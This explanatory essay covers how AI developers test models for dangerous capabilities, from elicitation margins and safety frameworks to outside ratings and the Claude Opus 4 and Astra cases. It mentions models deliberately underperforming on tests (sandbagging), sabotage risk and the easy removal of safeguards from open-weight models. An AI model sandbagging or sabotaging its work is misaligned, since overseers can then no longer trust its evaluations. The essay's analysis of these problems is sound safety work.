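Clymer's argument depends on the model staying on the developer's servers. If a new scaffold makes the model more dangerous, the developer can notice, test again and tighten its filters. Once the parameters have been published or stolen and leaked, the developer can still repeat the tests but can do little if they reveal a new danger. Attackers can also train the model themselves, so the testers no longer have that advantage over them. The testers would have to anticipate every method anyone might invent, and Clymer doubts that a developer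 can find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

Suppose new elicitation methods add 5 points a year to the score people can get from a fixed model. The margin then has to include 2.5 points for a model that the developer controls and retests every six months, but 25 points for a published model that people will use for five years. The model that scored 38 could pass with the first margin but not the second. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that models with public parameters are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and note that users can remove their safeguards relatively easily.

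Matching human attackers also gives little evidence about what a model might do by itself. The model might use abilities that no tester thought of, or do badly in tests on purpose (sandbagging). Clymer treats this as a separate problem, for which developers need either evidence that the model is not sandbagging or training that would remove the behaviour.

### What the frameworks require

Safety frameworks are documents in which developers set out their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's current policy both date from 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) says it is still the foundation of its approach. Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's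 safety and security chapter covers evaluations.

| Framework | Elicitation | Whose skill or resources to match | Margin and retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no set method | No general rule, although the weapons thresholds describe the people involved | No set margin. Risk reports every three to six months, and extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
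| OpenAI | Aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities | The attacker in OpenAI's description of the threat | No set margin. Frequent automated tests, with occasional "deep dives" to check them |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" scaffolds, computation and other aids | Systems that people are likely to build with the model | A "safety buffer" of unstated size. Tests before the first release and after important changes |
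| EU Code | State-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model | Relevant misuse actors, and the expected use of the model | A margin that allows for under-elicitation, with no set size. Further tests at points that the developer defines |

None of the four documents gives a number for the margin. The Code comes closest to the rule *s* + *m* ≥ *T*, because it requires the margin to cover under-elicitation. That requirement is in the Code's commitment on accepting risk, while Appendix 3 covers elicitation itself. The Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin.

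OpenAI also recognises the problem. Its framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging, the framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. This upper bound is effectively a margin, but OpenAI does not say how to calculate it.

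Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" work much like the two-margin policy. They are meant to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If the model is still far from that level, the company may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive, but a company under commercial pressure could also move the threshold to shrink its margin after an inconvenient result. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the company published its reasons.

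Google DeepMind says its evaluations must be conservative because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than its own staff to speed up that research with its models. It can therefore also look at how much the models have already helped its staff. Few other dangerous capabilities offer such evidence, because developers don't use their models for harmful work such as building biological weapons.

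Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more specific about elicitation than the company's current policy. It required tests on models without safety training, because attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and forecast how far results would improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

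Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic relies instead on published risk reports and on what the policy calls strong arguments for safety. The policy says Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This lets the company use better tests as they appear, but it also makes a bad decision harder to identify as a breach. A separate framework for complying with California's law on frontier AI also binds Anthropic.

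### Outside ratings and criticism

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

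The median was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for treating risk, which includes comparing test results with those thresholds. The reviewers believe thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

The ratings cover only what companies wrote down, and their actual elicitation could be better or worse than that. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. Written commitments still have some legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. However, the reviewers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove, for example, that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" scaffolds.

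Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that companies published test scores without explaining why those scores meant that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to its threshold for helping novices but had not crossed it, and did not say what result would have shown that it had.

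The companies had reported the rule's *s* but not its *T* or *m*. Publishing *T* and *m* would take little effort, and without them a reader can't tell whether a high score was within the limit or the company had moved the limit.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies elicited capabilities poorly. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing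 these examples because they were bad, so they show that large errors happen but not how often.

One reader replied that companies are right to demand very high scores before calling a model dangerous. The reader argued that existing tests overstate what models can do, because real work requires long-term memory and continuous learning and the tests don't, so under-elicitation matters less. This argument has some merit for biology, where choosing the right option in a quiz is very different from making something in a laboratory. But if a test is too easy in one respect and badly elicited in another, nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. The argument has also become weaker for hacking since 2025, because models now complete long attacks on simulated networks.

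The same reader could not see why Anthropic had called one of its new models possibly dangerous but not the other, and thought it should have explained its reasoning more openly. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman's main request does not depend on the answer, because a company can state what result would change its mind whichever test it uses.

### Claude Opus 4

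In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as the ASL-3 standard, although it had not established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4.

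Under the policy then in force, that was enough to require Anthropic to upgrade the safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level as well. The decision depended on whether the company could make a convincing case that the model was far enough below the threshold, so it required neither a score above *T* nor a figure for *m*.

The response also imposed a fairly small burden compared with withholding the model. Anthropic's report on the new safeguards describes classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who find ways around them, and procedures for fixing such flaws quickly. These measures focus on a narrow class of weapons, so a false alarm would have inconvenienced some scientists but would not have affected most users. Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model at the same time.

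Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without the ASL-3 safeguards because it judged the model to be below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic repeatedly said Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The objection is sound because a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer protects people only if the developer's standard of proof is high, and outsiders could not see what standard Anthropic had applied to Sonnet 4.

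As models improved, it became harder to rule out that they had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to what the policy would have required above the threshold. Doing some of the extra work without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold is another way to allow for doubt.

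### A test that may have erred upward

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in an upcoming model called Astra. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm could be far more disruptive than an unnecessary filter.

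In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models had compromised its hardest simulated network. In that test, according to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run cost an estimated $50 and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Most of the errors described so far make models look weaker than they are. This error made the task easier, so the result may overstate what the models can do.

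Extra access inflates a model's success rate more when the access would have been harder to obtain. Suppose a model always succeeds when given the access, but would have obtained it by itself only half the time. Its success rate without being given the access would be 50% instead of 100%. If it could almost never have obtained the access itself, the result would be much weaker evidence about an attack from outside, though it would still matter for an attacker who already had a stolen password.

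The clean way to measure how much the access helped is to correct the setup and rerun the test, as with a failure caused by a broken tool. Even if a typical run costs three times as much as the quickest one, twenty more runs would cost only about $3,000.

OpenAI did not need to wait for a retest, because it had already concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical capability. If a developer has no other evidence of danger, it has good reason to repeat the test before halting a whole programme because of one high score. In the meantime, it can keep the model off the market, which limits the harm if the score is right.
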